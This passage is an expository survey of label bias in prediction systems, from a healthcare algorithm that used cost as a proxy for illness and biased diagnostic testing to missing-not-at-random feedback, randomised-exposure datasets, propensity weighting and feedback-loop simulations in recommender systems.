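To see how much the choice of label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on two thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in what they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's score.

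| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did reasonably well at finding patients who were high on the other two outcomes, but the Black share of the selected group nearly doubled between the first row and the last. Changing the training target from total cost to chronic conditions captured less of the spending and more of the illness. The share of avoidable costs captured was almost unchanged, so a health system that wanted to prevent emergencies would have lost very little by switching.

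*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) revisits this choice among three labels to test AEquity, a metric based on how easily a model learns a label within each group. AEquity identified the biased label using a race-balanced sample of only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. However, the method works only if the candidates include a better label, which an insurer with only cost data would not have.

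### Doctors' discretion and the manufacturer's response

Doctors could have corrected the scores, since they decided whether to enrol many of the patients below the automatic cut-off. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random enrolment at the same rate within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have given 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors redressed a small part of the bias. Even that may overstate their effect, because the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% was not statistically significant (p = 0.83). The enrolled patients were also no sicker than a random draw, with 3.3% of all active chronic conditions compared with 3.4%. Enrolment also depended on eligibility rules and other factors missing from the data, so doctors' judgment only partly explains who enrolled.

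After the audit, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The two teams then kept the inputs and training procedure but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The result comes from past data and does not measure any change in the care that patients received. In 2019 the researchers described a wider rollout as a goal.

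In cardiology, an official tool now uses a different label from an earlier one. Coots and colleagues write that the Framingham Risk Score, an early calculator, predicted coronary heart disease but not heart failure, which was more common among Black people. The American Heart Association's newer PREVENT equations include heart failure in the outcome they predict.

### Need and expected benefit

Giving places to the sickest patients does the most good only if they gain the most from the programme, an assumption Obermeyer and colleagues state openly. Finding the patients who would gain most is a causal problem, because it requires estimating how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Some very ill patients may be too ill for a nurse's help to change much, while a moderately ill patient might avoid a hospital stay. The audit shows that the algorithm ranked patients poorly by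 illness, but not how much a different ranking would have improved the programme's effect on health.

Even a health system concerned only with its budget has reason to use avoidable cost instead of total cost as the label. These programmes are also meant to save money, and expensive patients offer the most to save, which is an argument for predicting total cost. But according to the evidence that Obermeyer and colleagues cite, the programmes do not reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent acute crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home.

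A label that measures benefit can also be biased. Coots and colleagues discuss a lung cancer model that predicts how many years of life a person would gain from screening. Black people in the United States have a lower life expectancy, which researchers attribute to social conditions such as income and place of residence. The model may therefore predict a smaller gain for them even when screening detects their cancers equally well.

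The same review shows that a large prediction error can have small consequences. For diabetes screening, a model that ignored race was clearly miscalibrated for several groups, yet it gave 94% of people the same recommendation as a model that included race. Including race raised the estimated benefit of screening by only 0.2%, under a simplified measure of costs and benefits. Most people whose recommendation changed were near the threshold, where the benefit of a blood test is about equal to its cost. This reasoning does not apply to a programme with limited places, because capacity sets the cut-off and a patient just below it may lose a great deal.

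### When an untested patient counts as healthy

Labelling untested patients healthy does not always put the less tested group at a disadvantage. In 2022, Chang and colleagues worked out when it makes a model rank patients less accurately in one group than in another. If the groups have the same recorded characteristics and the same risk given those characteristics, undertesting one of them creates no gap in ranking accuracy, which agrees with the image experiments in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*. If recorded characteristics differ, undertesting the higher-risk group can create a gap, but undertesting the lower-risk group does not under the proof's simplifying assumptions. Healthy people who go untested are still labelled correctly.

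To find out how unequal testing is in practice, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, examined about 878,000 visits to the emergency departments of two US teaching hospitals. They paired Black and White patients of the same age and sex who had the same main complaint and the same urgency score. Before matching, White patients at the Boston hospital were 9.1 percentage points more likely to have a complete blood count. After matching, the differences were much smaller:

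| Test | Boston: White minus Black | Michigan: White minus Black |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Metabolic panel | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Blood culture | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Troponin (a sign of heart damage) | −2.1 points | −2.2 points |

Only about a tenth of the matched patients in Boston had a blood culture, so a gap of 0.9 percentage points means that Black patients were roughly 8% less likely to have one. Several definitions of sepsis depend on this test. The gap for troponin tests is in the opposite direction, so no single adjustment for race would suit every test-based label. The records do not show why doctors ordered a test or whether the patient needed it. Some of the blood culture gap could come from unnecessary tests on White patients, which would bias the labels very little.

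Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, propose a correction:

1. Train a disease model on tested patients only.
2. Train a second model to estimate each patient's chance of being tested.
3. Give each untested patient the disease model's predicted probability as a provisional label.
4. Retrain the disease model on everyone. Treat a missing test as evidence of health only to the extent that similar patients usually get tested.
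5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions settle.

To check the method against patients whose true condition was known, the researchers took 5,301 hospital patients, about 90% of whom had been tested for sepsis, treated their records as correct, and then hid results according to various invented testing policies. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, where guessing gives 0.5. The corrected model had a median score of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on the full labels. In a separate simulation with invented data, the correction raised the score from 0.657 to 0.787, but training on tested patients alone scored higher, at 0.815, with a somewhat larger gap between groups. Like weighting, the method requires results to be missing at random given the recorded facts, and it provides no information about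 kinds of patient whom doctors never test.

Disease stage at diagnosis is another source of information. Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, note that predictors and recorded diagnoses alone cannot correct for unequal diagnosis. The same non-identifiability affects clicks and ratings. Their model adds test records and disease stage. If many of a group's diagnoses come at a late stage, its members probably spent a long time ill and undiagnosed. The model estimates how many diagnoses the group would have had if doctors had tested its members as often as those of a better-monitored group.

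In simulations, the undertested group had 1.34 times as many cases as an uncorrected model predicted, and the correction lowered the ratio to 1.02. The researchers then applied the method to chronic kidney disease in UK health records, where patients with diabetes had about ten times the odds of getting a relevant urine test in a six-month period. For patients without diabetes, the correction lowered the ratio from 1.55 to 1.01. This second comparison uses an estimated target, because nobody observed what more frequent testing would have found. The method also assumes that late-stage disease prompts testing equally often in both groups. That assumption would fail for people who cannot reach a clinic however ill they are.

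### Blood tests for everyone

UK Biobank, a long-running health study, avoids the problem of selective testing. It took blood from its participants when they enrolled between 2006 and 2010, whether or not a doctor would have ordered a test. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, compared those results with the medical records of 186,449 participants:

| | Diabetes | Chronic kidney disease | Anaemia |
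|---|---|---|---|
| Blood result in the disease range but no diagnosis or treatment on record | 19% | 32% | 62% |
| Of these people, recorded within five years | 81% | 55% | 31% |
| Recorded within a year of a first abnormal result in primary care | 81% | 37% | 38% |

The last row shows that people without a diagnosis have often been tested. For both kidney disease and anaemia, most people still had no diagnosis a year after their own doctor's practice had received an abnormal result. A doctor may reasonably decide that a borderline value needs no diagnosis, and one abnormal result does not establish a disease. Of the people with anaemia-range results who remained undiagnosed and later gave blood again, only 26% were still in that range.

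The researchers then trained models on the same inputs with different labels and used each to choose which 10% of undiagnosed people to test. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 26% fewer people with diabetes-range results than models trained on the blood results. The shortfall was 23% for kidney disease and 29% for anaemia. The anaemia shortfall grew to 48% with the stricter threshold, so borderline cases do not explain it.

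For diabetes, the whole shortfall was among non-white participants. The model trained on diagnoses found 32% of the undiagnosed non-white participants with diabetes-range results, and the model trained on blood results found 89%. The share found among white participants was the same for both models. To reach 89%, the model trained on blood results selected 74% of all undiagnosed non-white participants for testing, of whom only about 3% had a diabetes-range result. Jeong and colleagues add that Black and South Asian people may have higher HbA1c at the same blood sugar, which could explain part of the difference. This could also affect the HbA1c comparison in Obermeyer and colleagues' audit.

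Disadvantaged groups had more complete records of anaemia, contrary to the usual pattern. Among undiagnosed people with anaemia-range results, doctors recorded the condition within five years more often in the most deprived fifth of participants than in the least deprived, by 11 percentage points, and more often in non-white than in white participants, by 14 points. Severity did not explain either difference. A developer who adjusted the labels for the usual direction of bias would have made them less accurate.

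Evaluating a model against later diagnoses can also be misleading. Of the anaemia models trained on different labels, the one that best predicted diagnoses over the next five years was the worst at identifying who had low haemoglobin at enrolment. A later diagnosis also depends on a doctor noticing the illness, so this test rewards a model for predicting whose illness doctors will notice.

### Leaving predictors out

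Sometimes a proxy is the only label available. More predictors usually improve the prediction of the proxy, but Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove that they can worsen the prediction of the need. With Y* for the need and Y for the proxy as before, let X be the predictors that the model keeps and Z the predictor in question. The larger model predicts Ŷ(X,Z) = E[Y | X, Z] and the smaller one predicts Ŷ(X) = E[Y | X]. The larger model's squared error on the need, minus the smaller model's, is

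(E[Ŷ(X,Z)²] − E[Ŷ(X)²]) + 2 × (E[Y* × Ŷ(X)] − E[Y* × Ŷ(X,Z)]).

The first bracket is never negative, because adding a predictor never reduces the spread of the predictions. If the larger model's predictions are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the need among people with the same X, the second bracket is not negative either, and the smaller model is at least as accurate as the larger one. When the larger model is linear in Z, this condition holds if Z's correlations with the proxy and the need have opposite signs among people with the same X.

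The researchers illustrate the condition with arrests, a common proxy for crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. That person is also more likely to be arrested again, for the same reason. Adding the neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrests but worsens its predictions of crime, if the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour.

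Past medical spending may work in a similar way. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future costs, using a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. One model used 150 predictors, and the other used only the 128 that describe current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model enrolled more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. Because the test removed all 22 predictors together, it does not show which of them made the larger model do worse.

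If the proxy differs from the need only by random error unrelated to the predictors, extra predictors do not hurt and usually help, so leaving out predictors is not a general rule. Checking the condition also requires the correlation between Z and the need, which a developer with only a proxy cannot calculate. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the need in a small subset of people, or testing the choice of predictors under a range of assumptions.

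### What an AI developer would need

An audit of this design shows whether people with the same score have the same need, and how a different label would change who is selected. Obermeyer and colleagues could run one because they had the scores, the costs, the patients' race and a separate record of illness for the same people. For an assistant trained on thumbs-up ratings, the score would come from the reward model. The developer would randomly sample conversations, including those that nobody rated, and find out whether each answer helped, perhaps by asking the user or having an expert check the result. If answers with equal reward scores helped one group of users less often than another, the ratings would be a biased label for helpfulness.

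The separate measure must not depend on the same kind of access or willingness as the label. This rules out a survey with a low response rate and an AI judge trained on the ratings. The developer also needs to know which users had less access or were less inclined to respond, and an assistant's logs may not show this.

The comparison also needs a large sample, because it has to be made between answers with similar scores. With 1,000 randomly chosen conversations from each of two groups, and about half of the answers helpful, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 4.4 percentage points. Obermeyer and colleagues started with nearly 50,000 patients, but only around 530 of their yearly records belonged to Black patients above the 97th percentile.

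An audit cannot cover people who are missing from its data. The hospital study included no uninsured patients, and UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier and less deprived than the British population. For the people an audit does cover, a modest set of direct measurements can also serve as training data. Jeong and colleagues tested this with blood results from a random 10% of their training participants. For diabetes and kidney disease, a model trained directly on those results did as well as a statistical correction for unequal recording, and for anaemia it did better.

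## Randomised exposure: what recommendation logs leave out

UK Biobank's blood tests revealed illnesses that doctors had not recorded. The operator of a recommender system can run a similar check by showing people items chosen at random and recording how they respond. Comparing those responses with the ordinary log shows how much the log depends on which items the service showed and which ones users chose to rate.

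### From behaviour to a training target

A recommender system works from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most cells are empty. Designers fill the others with a star rating, a 1 for a click, or a watch ratio, which is the time a person spent playing a video divided by its length. Matrix factorisation, a common model, gives every user and every item a short list of numbers. It predicts a cell by multiplying the user's list and the item's list entry by entry and adding the products. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions match the filled cells. The service then recommends to each user the items whose empty cells have the highest predictions.

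The choice of target often depends on the screen. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with more than 300 million daily users, shows thumbnails in two columns on one screen, where a click shows interest. On another screen videos start automatically, so viewing time has to replace the click. Designers then also have to choose a threshold. *KuaiRec* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) counts a video as liked if the person watched it for more than twice its length, while *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* (2024) sets the threshold at one full length for the same data. A video played one and a half times therefore counts as liked only under the second rule.

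*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) reviews how recommendation data can mislead a model. Exposure bias arises because the data has no entries for items a person never saw. Position bias arises because people look at the top of a list first and tend to trust it, so lower items get few clicks. Popularity bias arises because popular items supply most of the training data, and the model then recommends them even more. Ratings also have selection bias, since users decide which items to rate.

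In the film ratings that Raja and Vats examined, a subset of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the records. If training gives every record equal weight, a user with 1,000 records influences the model 100 times as much as a user with 10. Correcting for item exposure does not remove this imbalance between users.

### Random songs on Yahoo's radio service

LaunchCast was Yahoo's internet radio service. Listeners could rate the current song from one to five stars, and the service used the ratings to choose later songs. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) recruited US listeners through a link in the player in August and September 2006. Each participant rated ten songs drawn at random from a fixed set of 1,000 and could listen to a 30-second clip of each. There were 35,786 participants, and the main analysis used 5,400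 who already had at least ten ratings in the LaunchCast database.

Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs than among the songs the same people had rated in ordinary use. About 1,700 ratings were for songs the person had already rated, and these mostly agreed with the earlier ratings, so people had not simply become harsher during the study.

The random ratings also made it possible to estimate propensities. The researchers took 400 participants and divided the frequency of each star rating in the ordinary log by its frequency among the random songs:

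| Rating the person would give | Chance that the log contains it |
|---|---|
| 1 star | 1.4% |
| 2 stars | 1.1% |
| 3 stars | 2.7% |
| 4 stars | 6.3% |
| 5 stars | 22.5% |

Suppose listeners would give each of the five ratings equally often, for a true average of 3 stars. With these propensities, two thirds of the logged ratings would be five stars, and the logged average would be 4.4.

These estimates combine exposure with willingness to respond. When the researchers asked people how often they rate songs, 78% answered "very often" for songs they hate, 94% for songs they love and 37% for songs they feel neutral about. Yet the log contained only about 1.4% of the one-star ratings. People may overstate how often they rate, but most of the gap is more likely due to LaunchCast seldom playing them songs they hated, which a survey of rating habits alone would not have shown.

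Marlin and colleagues caution that different rating distributions do not prove that ratings are missing not at random, because a richer model of users and songs might explain the difference. They consider the survey strong additional evidence, since 65% of respondents said their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it.

The researchers then trained two models on ordinary ratings and tested them on random songs. A model that ignored the missing ratings was wrong by 1.21 stars on average. A model that used the five propensities in the table was wrong by 0.71 stars. When the second model had to learn the propensities itself, it still beat the first, but its error stayed well above 0.71, even when it started from the random-song estimates. It tended to converge on a solution in which almost every missing rating was a two. The ordinary log alone was not enough to identify the propensities.

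Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, compared several models on songs that users had chosen to rate and on songs picked at random. On the chosen songs, the model that ignored the pattern of missing ratings predicted ratings better than two models that accounted for it. On the random songs, those two models were clearly better. A developer who tested the models on a held-back part of the log, as is usual, would therefore have chosen the one that did worse on random songs.

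### Coats, videos and complete tables

The Coat dataset comes from a simulated online shop. Schnabel and colleagues asked 290 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to browse 300 coats and find the one they most wanted to buy. Each worker then rated 24 of the coats they had looked at and 16 that the researchers picked at random. The workers had no money at stake and spent only one session in the shop, so the data resemble a laboratory experiment more than a commercial log. *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (2025) reports that models' scores on the self-chosen ratings are far from their scores on the random ratings.

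For KuaiRec, Gao and colleagues tried to fill every cell in a table of users and videos. They first selected a group of users and a group of videos where most of the users had already watched most of the videos. Over the next 15 days, Kuaishou inserted the videos each user had not yet watched into that user's feed. The resulting table covers 1,411 users and 3,327 videos and is 99.6% full. The empty cells are for videos by people whom a user had blocked. A separate table of ordinary viewing, with 7,176 users and 10,728 videos, is 16.3% full.

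The complete table let the researchers measure how missing cells affect an evaluation. They hid between 10% and 90% of the cells, either at random or in a pattern that left more cells visible for popular or well-liked videos, and then ranked eight recommenders on what remained. One recommender, which always suggested the videos with the most likes, did well when the test contained only a few cells, mostly from well-liked videos, but got worse as the test approached the full table. Its early results were good because the recommender and the method for selecting test cells both favoured well-liked videos. An evaluation based on an ordinary log can likewise overrate a new recommender that resembles the one that produced the log.

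Sparse data can distort a comparison of recommenders even when exposure is random. Hiding cells at random left the ranking unchanged when each simulated user was looking for one particular video, but changed it when a user would accept any of several videos, which is more realistic. Four of the eight recommenders could ask questions, such as whether the user wanted sports videos, and these questions helped more often when the table contained more videos that the user liked. Filling the hidden cells with a model's predictions only partly solved the problem.

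*KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a larger dataset, collected by randomising some recommendations in the live Kuaishou app. In April and May 2022, whenever the app prepared a list of videos for one of the selected users, it had a fixed probability of replacing one of them with a video drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. It made 1,186,059 such replacements and recorded 12 kinds of response, including clicks, likes, "hate" reactions and viewing time. The paper explains how the data were collected and suggests uses for them, but does not compare random with ordinary feedback.

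| Dataset | People | Items | Random or complete feedback | Share of all possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo songs | 5,400 | 1,000 | 54,000 ratings | 1% |
| Coat | 290 | 300 | 4,640 ratings | 5.3% |
| KuaiRec | 1,411 | 3,327 | 4,676,570 viewing records | 99.6% |
| KuaiRand | 27,285 | 7,583 | 1,186,059 responses | 0.6% |

### Who appears in the randomised data

When items are shown at random, the people who see them are not necessarily a random sample. KuaiRand began with more than 200,000 users and kept only those who had received at least ten random videos. People who spend more time in the app receive more random videos, so this rule kept the heaviest users, fewer than 14% of the original group. They received about 322 million ordinary recommendations in a month, or roughly 380 per person per day. The Yahoo analysis has a similar filter. The 5,400 listeners with at least ten earlier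 ratings were about 15% of the participants, and all the participants had noticed a link and chosen to click on it.

KuaiRec includes only users and videos that already had a dense viewing history. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces popularity bias. They also tested whether the sample resembles Kuaishou as a whole and found no significant difference on any of 12 features. But the user features were age, location, operating system and the channels through which people registered or made purchases. None measured how much a person used the app, although a sample chosen for dense viewing is most likely to be unusual in that respect.

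The items come from restricted pools too. The Yahoo songs all had at least 500 existing ratings, so the study contains no obscure music. Kuaishou's pool had 7,583 videos, while the same users saw 32 million in their ordinary feeds. Within these pools, the random data correct for exposure and, where people had to rate everything they were given, for the choice of what to rate. They provide no information about people who tried the service once and left, or who never had access to it.

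### How well weighting works on random items

Schnabel and colleagues trained two versions of a matrix factorisation model on self-chosen ratings. One gave every rating equal weight, and the other used inverse propensity weighting. The table shows their mean squared errors on random items:

| Test set | Unweighted | Weighted | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo songs | 1.891 | 0.989 | 48% |
| Coat | 1.202 | 1.093 | 9% |

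On the Yahoo songs, a typical error fell from about 1.4 stars to 1.0. On the coats it barely changed, from 1.10 stars to 1.05. The two results relied on different kinds of propensity. For Yahoo, the researchers set aside 5% of the random ratings and used Bayes' rule:

P(recorded | rating r) = P(rating r | recorded) × P(recorded) / P(rating r).

If the ordinary log contains 5% of all possible ratings, half of those are five stars, and randomly chosen songs earn five stars 10% of the time, then the chance of recording a five-star rating is 0.5 × 0.05 / 0.10, or 25%. Both terms in the numerator come from the log, and the denominator comes from the random ratings. Propensities estimated this way depend on the rating itself, so they can correct for ratings that are missing not at random.

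For Coat, the researchers estimated the propensities without random ratings. They used the worker's gender, age group, location and interest in fashion, and the coat's type, colour and promotion in the shop, to predict which coats the worker would rate. This assumes that taste has no effect on the choice beyond these features. That assumption may explain the smaller improvement, but it may also be that browsing 300 coats in one sitting produced less bias than years of personalised radio.

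More elaborate methods have not always done better. Schnabel and colleagues also tested a Bayesian model designed for ratings that are missing not at random. Its error on the Yahoo songs was 2.175, higher than the unweighted model's and about the same as the 2.166 of a version that assumed ratings were missing at random. *Multiple Robust Learning for Recommendation* (2022) found that doubly robust methods did only about as well as plain weighting on Coat and Yahoo, and suggests that inaccurate predictions for the missing ratings may be the reason. It proposes combining several propensity models with several prediction models, and reports significant improvements over the earlier methods on both datasets.

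*Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* reports that most of the correction methods it tested beat an unweighted model on Coat, Yahoo and KuaiRec. This agreement is encouraging, but the results are not fully independent, because much of the field has relied on the same two small sets of random ratings for years. Researchers who keep refining methods against Coat's 4,640 random ratings may partly be fitting them to the quirks of the 290 workers who rated the coats.

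### Propensities borrowed from popularity

Most services have no random ratings from which to estimate propensities. *TDR-CL* (2022) estimates them from ordinary data alone and uses the random ratings only for testing, which is closer to what a developer would face. A simpler and very common approach is to assume that exposure follows popularity. Saito and colleagues set the propensity of item i to

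(clicks on i / clicks on the most popular item)^0.5.

A song with a hundredth of the top song's clicks gets a propensity of 0.1, so each click on it counts ten times.

This formula treats popularity as a result of exposure, although people also click more on things they like. Suppose a service shows two songs to 1,000 people each, and 400 click on the first and 100 on the second. Exposure is equal, so the first song is four times as appealing. Dividing each count by its popularity-based propensity shrinks the ratio to two. With an exponent of 1 instead of 0.5, the two songs would come out equally appealing, however many clicks each received. The exponent sets how much of an item's success is attributed to exposure, and the log cannot show which value is right.

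Even so, the assumption helped on the Yahoo data. Saito and colleagues converted the ordinary ratings into clicks and tested their method on random songs. They scored each ranking by discounted cumulative gain, which gives more credit for liked songs near the top of a list. For the top five places, their method scored 20.4% higher than an earlier method that models exposure but does not divide by it. Among the less popular half of the songs, it scored 11.8% higher than the best alternative, but it did worse than the earlier method when only the top recommendation counted. The researchers suspect this is because the propensities are the same for every user, although some users are far more active than others. Such propensities also cannot correct for people's unequal access, because a click on a given song receives the same weight whether it comes from a daily listener or from someone who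 can rarely get online.

Onishi, Hayashi and Kamigaito (2025), in *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders*, argue that the usual formula penalises popular items too heavily. Nearly everyone has already heard of a very popular film, so a difference in views between two such films probably reflects taste. Their alternative is

propensity = 1 / (1 + exp(−α − β × log(N + 1))),

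where N is the number of recorded interactions with the item, β controls how strongly the propensity rises with N, and α sets the midpoint. The propensity levels off near 1 for the most popular items, which then all receive similar weights. On a set of 20 million film ratings, this weighting raised the share of the catalogue that appeared in anyone's top 100 recommendations by more than 280%, and on Netflix data by about 150%, with no loss of accuracy.

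Onishi and colleagues measured that accuracy on held-back parts of the ordinary logs. The result shows that a service can recommend a much wider range of films and still predict recorded behaviour just as well. Finding out whether people would like the extra films would require a test on random exposure. Marlin and Zemel's reversal is a reason for caution, since accuracy on an ordinary log can favour the worse model.

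### Clipping and its price

Practitioners often limit the largest weights by setting a minimum propensity, which is called clipping. Saito and colleagues chose a minimum between 0.01 and 0.1. Suppose a service shows an item to 1% of users, and half of all users would click on it if they saw it. Without clipping, each click counts 100 times and the estimated appeal averages 50%. With a minimum of 0.1, each click counts ten times. This cuts the random variation in the estimate to a tenth, but it also cuts the average estimate to 5%. Clipping restores much of the original bias for the items that people saw least.

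In simulations with known preferences, Saito and colleagues found that weighting always beat an unweighted model, but by less as exposure became more uneven. Raja and Vats, who also simulated exposure, got their best results when the bias was moderate. When the bias was extreme, so few records covered the neglected items that their effective sample size fell sharply.

### What random exposure costs

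Showing people random items makes the service worse for them, at least briefly. The Yahoo listeners gave far fewer high ratings to random songs than to their usual ones. Kuaishou also inserted its random videos without telling users, which may be acceptable for dance clips but would be harder to defend for health advice. Both services limited the risk by choosing which items went into the random pool, and Kuaishou removed advertisements and spam first.

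The main reply to this objection is that a small amount of random exposure may be enough. Gao and colleagues withhold the probability that Kuaishou inserted a random video as commercially sensitive, but their totals imply that random videos made up roughly 0.7% of what these users saw during the experiment. Even if every random video was worthless to the viewer, the direct loss would be about one video in 140. The total loss could be larger if a bad video makes someone close the app.

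Data released by ZOZO, a Japanese fashion retailer, allow a direct estimate of how many clicks are lost when recommendations are random. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Aihara and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment on ZOZO's shopping site in which about a tenth of the recommendations were random and an adaptive algorithm chose the others. In the campaign that covered all 80 items, shoppers clicked on 0.35% of the random recommendations and 0.50% of the adaptive ones. Random recommendations therefore drew 30% fewer clicks, and making a tenth of recommendations random reduced total clicks by about 3% compared with using only adaptive ones. At the same rates, making 1% random would reduce clicks by about 0.3%. The shop had already selected these 80 items, so random choices from a full catalogue would probably do worse.

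A small number of random ratings can bring a large benefit. Schnabel and colleagues estimated the Yahoo propensities from 2,700 random ratings, which were 5% of the random ratings and less than 1% of the number of ordinary ratings. Weighting with those propensities roughly halved the squared error. Marlin and colleagues needed only 4,000 random ratings, ten from each of 400 people, to estimate propensities that worked for thousands of other listeners.

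A small amount of random exposure is much less informative about individual items. Videos in the KuaiRand pool appeared at random an average of about 156 times each. If 5% of viewers would like a video, the margin of error on that figure after 156 showings is about 3.4 percentage points, too wide to distinguish most videos from one another. Random exposure on this scale is more useful for estimating propensities and comparing whole recommenders than for finding individual neglected videos that viewers would like.

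### Engagement and what people say they want

Even a complete table of responses records only the response the designer chose to measure. Gao and colleagues used viewing time because likes were too sparse, and Kuaishou's data analysts advised them that watching a video twice is a strong sign of preference. KuaiRec's rule therefore requires 20 seconds of viewing for a ten-second video and six minutes for a three-minute one, so it probably favours short videos. The complete table removes the uncertainty about who saw what, but it can't be used to test whether watching a video twice is a sign of preference.

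Zhu and colleagues give two examples of engagement that does not reflect preference. A sensational title may attract clicks from people who then find the video disappointing. A person may often eat at a nearby fast-food restaurant because it is quick, yet travel across town for the hot pot they really enjoy. Randomising exposure would give an accurate estimate of how often people click or visit, but a service that maximised those rates would still recommend more sensational titles and more fast food.

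*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an early 2023 audit of Twitter's ranking algorithm that compared engagement with what users say they want. For each of about 800 users, the researchers collected the first tweets in the personalised feed, which Twitter ranked largely by predicted engagement, and the most recent tweets from the accounts the user followed. They then asked each user about tweets from both sets, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like these. Each user judged both sets, so the differences in their answers cannot be due to not having seen the chronological tweets.

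Overall, users said they slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm selected, so engagement did contain some information about what they wanted. But they did not prefer its selection of political tweets to the chronological one, which an average across all topics would have hidden. The algorithm selected more political tweets that expressed anger or hostility towards the other side, and users reported that these tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents.

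The researchers also tried ranking the collected tweets by users' stated preferences. This reduced angry and hostile content, but it may also have reinforced echo chambers, because people tended to prefer tweets from their own political side. The new ranking did better at showing people what they ask for, but if the designer's definition of need includes contact with opposing views, stated preference is another proxy.

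Stated preferences are also hard to collect in large numbers. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) uses an extension of a film dataset in which people said how interested they were in watching particular films. The original dataset has 32 million ratings from 200,948 users, but the judgments of interest come from 51 active users of the site, who judged only films that at least one of several algorithms had recommended.

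## Simulations of repeated retraining: how missing users stay missing

Random exposure shows how far a log departs from people's preferences at one moment. Services retrain on new logs again and again, so a gap in one round's data can shape what the next round records. This can happen in two ways. In an exposure loop, people stay but items drop out of the data:

1. The system recommends items that earlier users clicked.
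2. People choose mostly from what they see, and the log records their clicks.
3. The next model trains on that log, in which unseen items have gained no clicks.

In a retention loop, the people drop out:

1. The system serves one group worse than another.
2. More of that group's members leave.
3. The next training set contains fewer of them. A model that minimises average error then gives their needs less weight and serves those who remain even worse.

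*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls the retention loop a "sampling feedback loop" and notes that in extreme cases a group disappears from the training data. Most of the evidence for both loops comes from simulated users.

### Exposure loops

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. Ten new items appeared each round, and every user chose one item they had not chosen before. Users knew on average 98% of the enjoyment an item would give them, but they also favoured items near the top of the list. An item in tenth place had to look about six times as good as the one in first place to be chosen over it.

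The researchers compared training the recommenders once with retraining them repeatedly. In one version, users saw new items in random order for 50 rounds, the recommenders trained once, and the simulation ran for another 50 rounds. In the other, the random period lasted ten rounds, and the recommenders then retrained every round for 90 rounds. To measure how alike people's behaviour became, they paired each user with the one the recommender considered most similar. They divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen, then compared the result with the same pair's overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes.

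After a single training, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated retraining, it kept growing past the ideal level for every recommender except the random one, without a matching gain in enjoyment. The users who lost the most enjoyment were generally those whose choices had become most like their neighbour's.

This result depends heavily on how the pairs are formed. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, rebuilt the simulation and at first paired users by their true tastes, a one-line change from the original code. With this pairing, two of the recommenders, including matrix factorisation, made users' behaviour less alike than the ideal recommender did. Both ways of pairing users are reasonable, so the simulation is weak evidence that retraining generally makes people's choices too similar.

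*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) simulated 20 rounds of recommendations and choices, starting from about a million real film ratings by 6,040 people. Women had supplied a quarter of the ratings. Over the rounds, the mix of genres in women's records moved further from its starting point than the mix in men's records, and towards the population average. The simulated users chose films only by their position in the list, so their records would drift even if no real person's taste had changed. The researchers describe this as a change in recorded preferences, but a recommender trained on such records would treat it as a change in taste.

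The same work gives a simple formula for the speed of the drift. If a log holds D ratings and a round adds K more, for films that are on average θ more popular, the average popularity in the log rises by

K × θ / (D + K).

A long history therefore slows the loop, while a service that trains only on recent clicks drifts faster.

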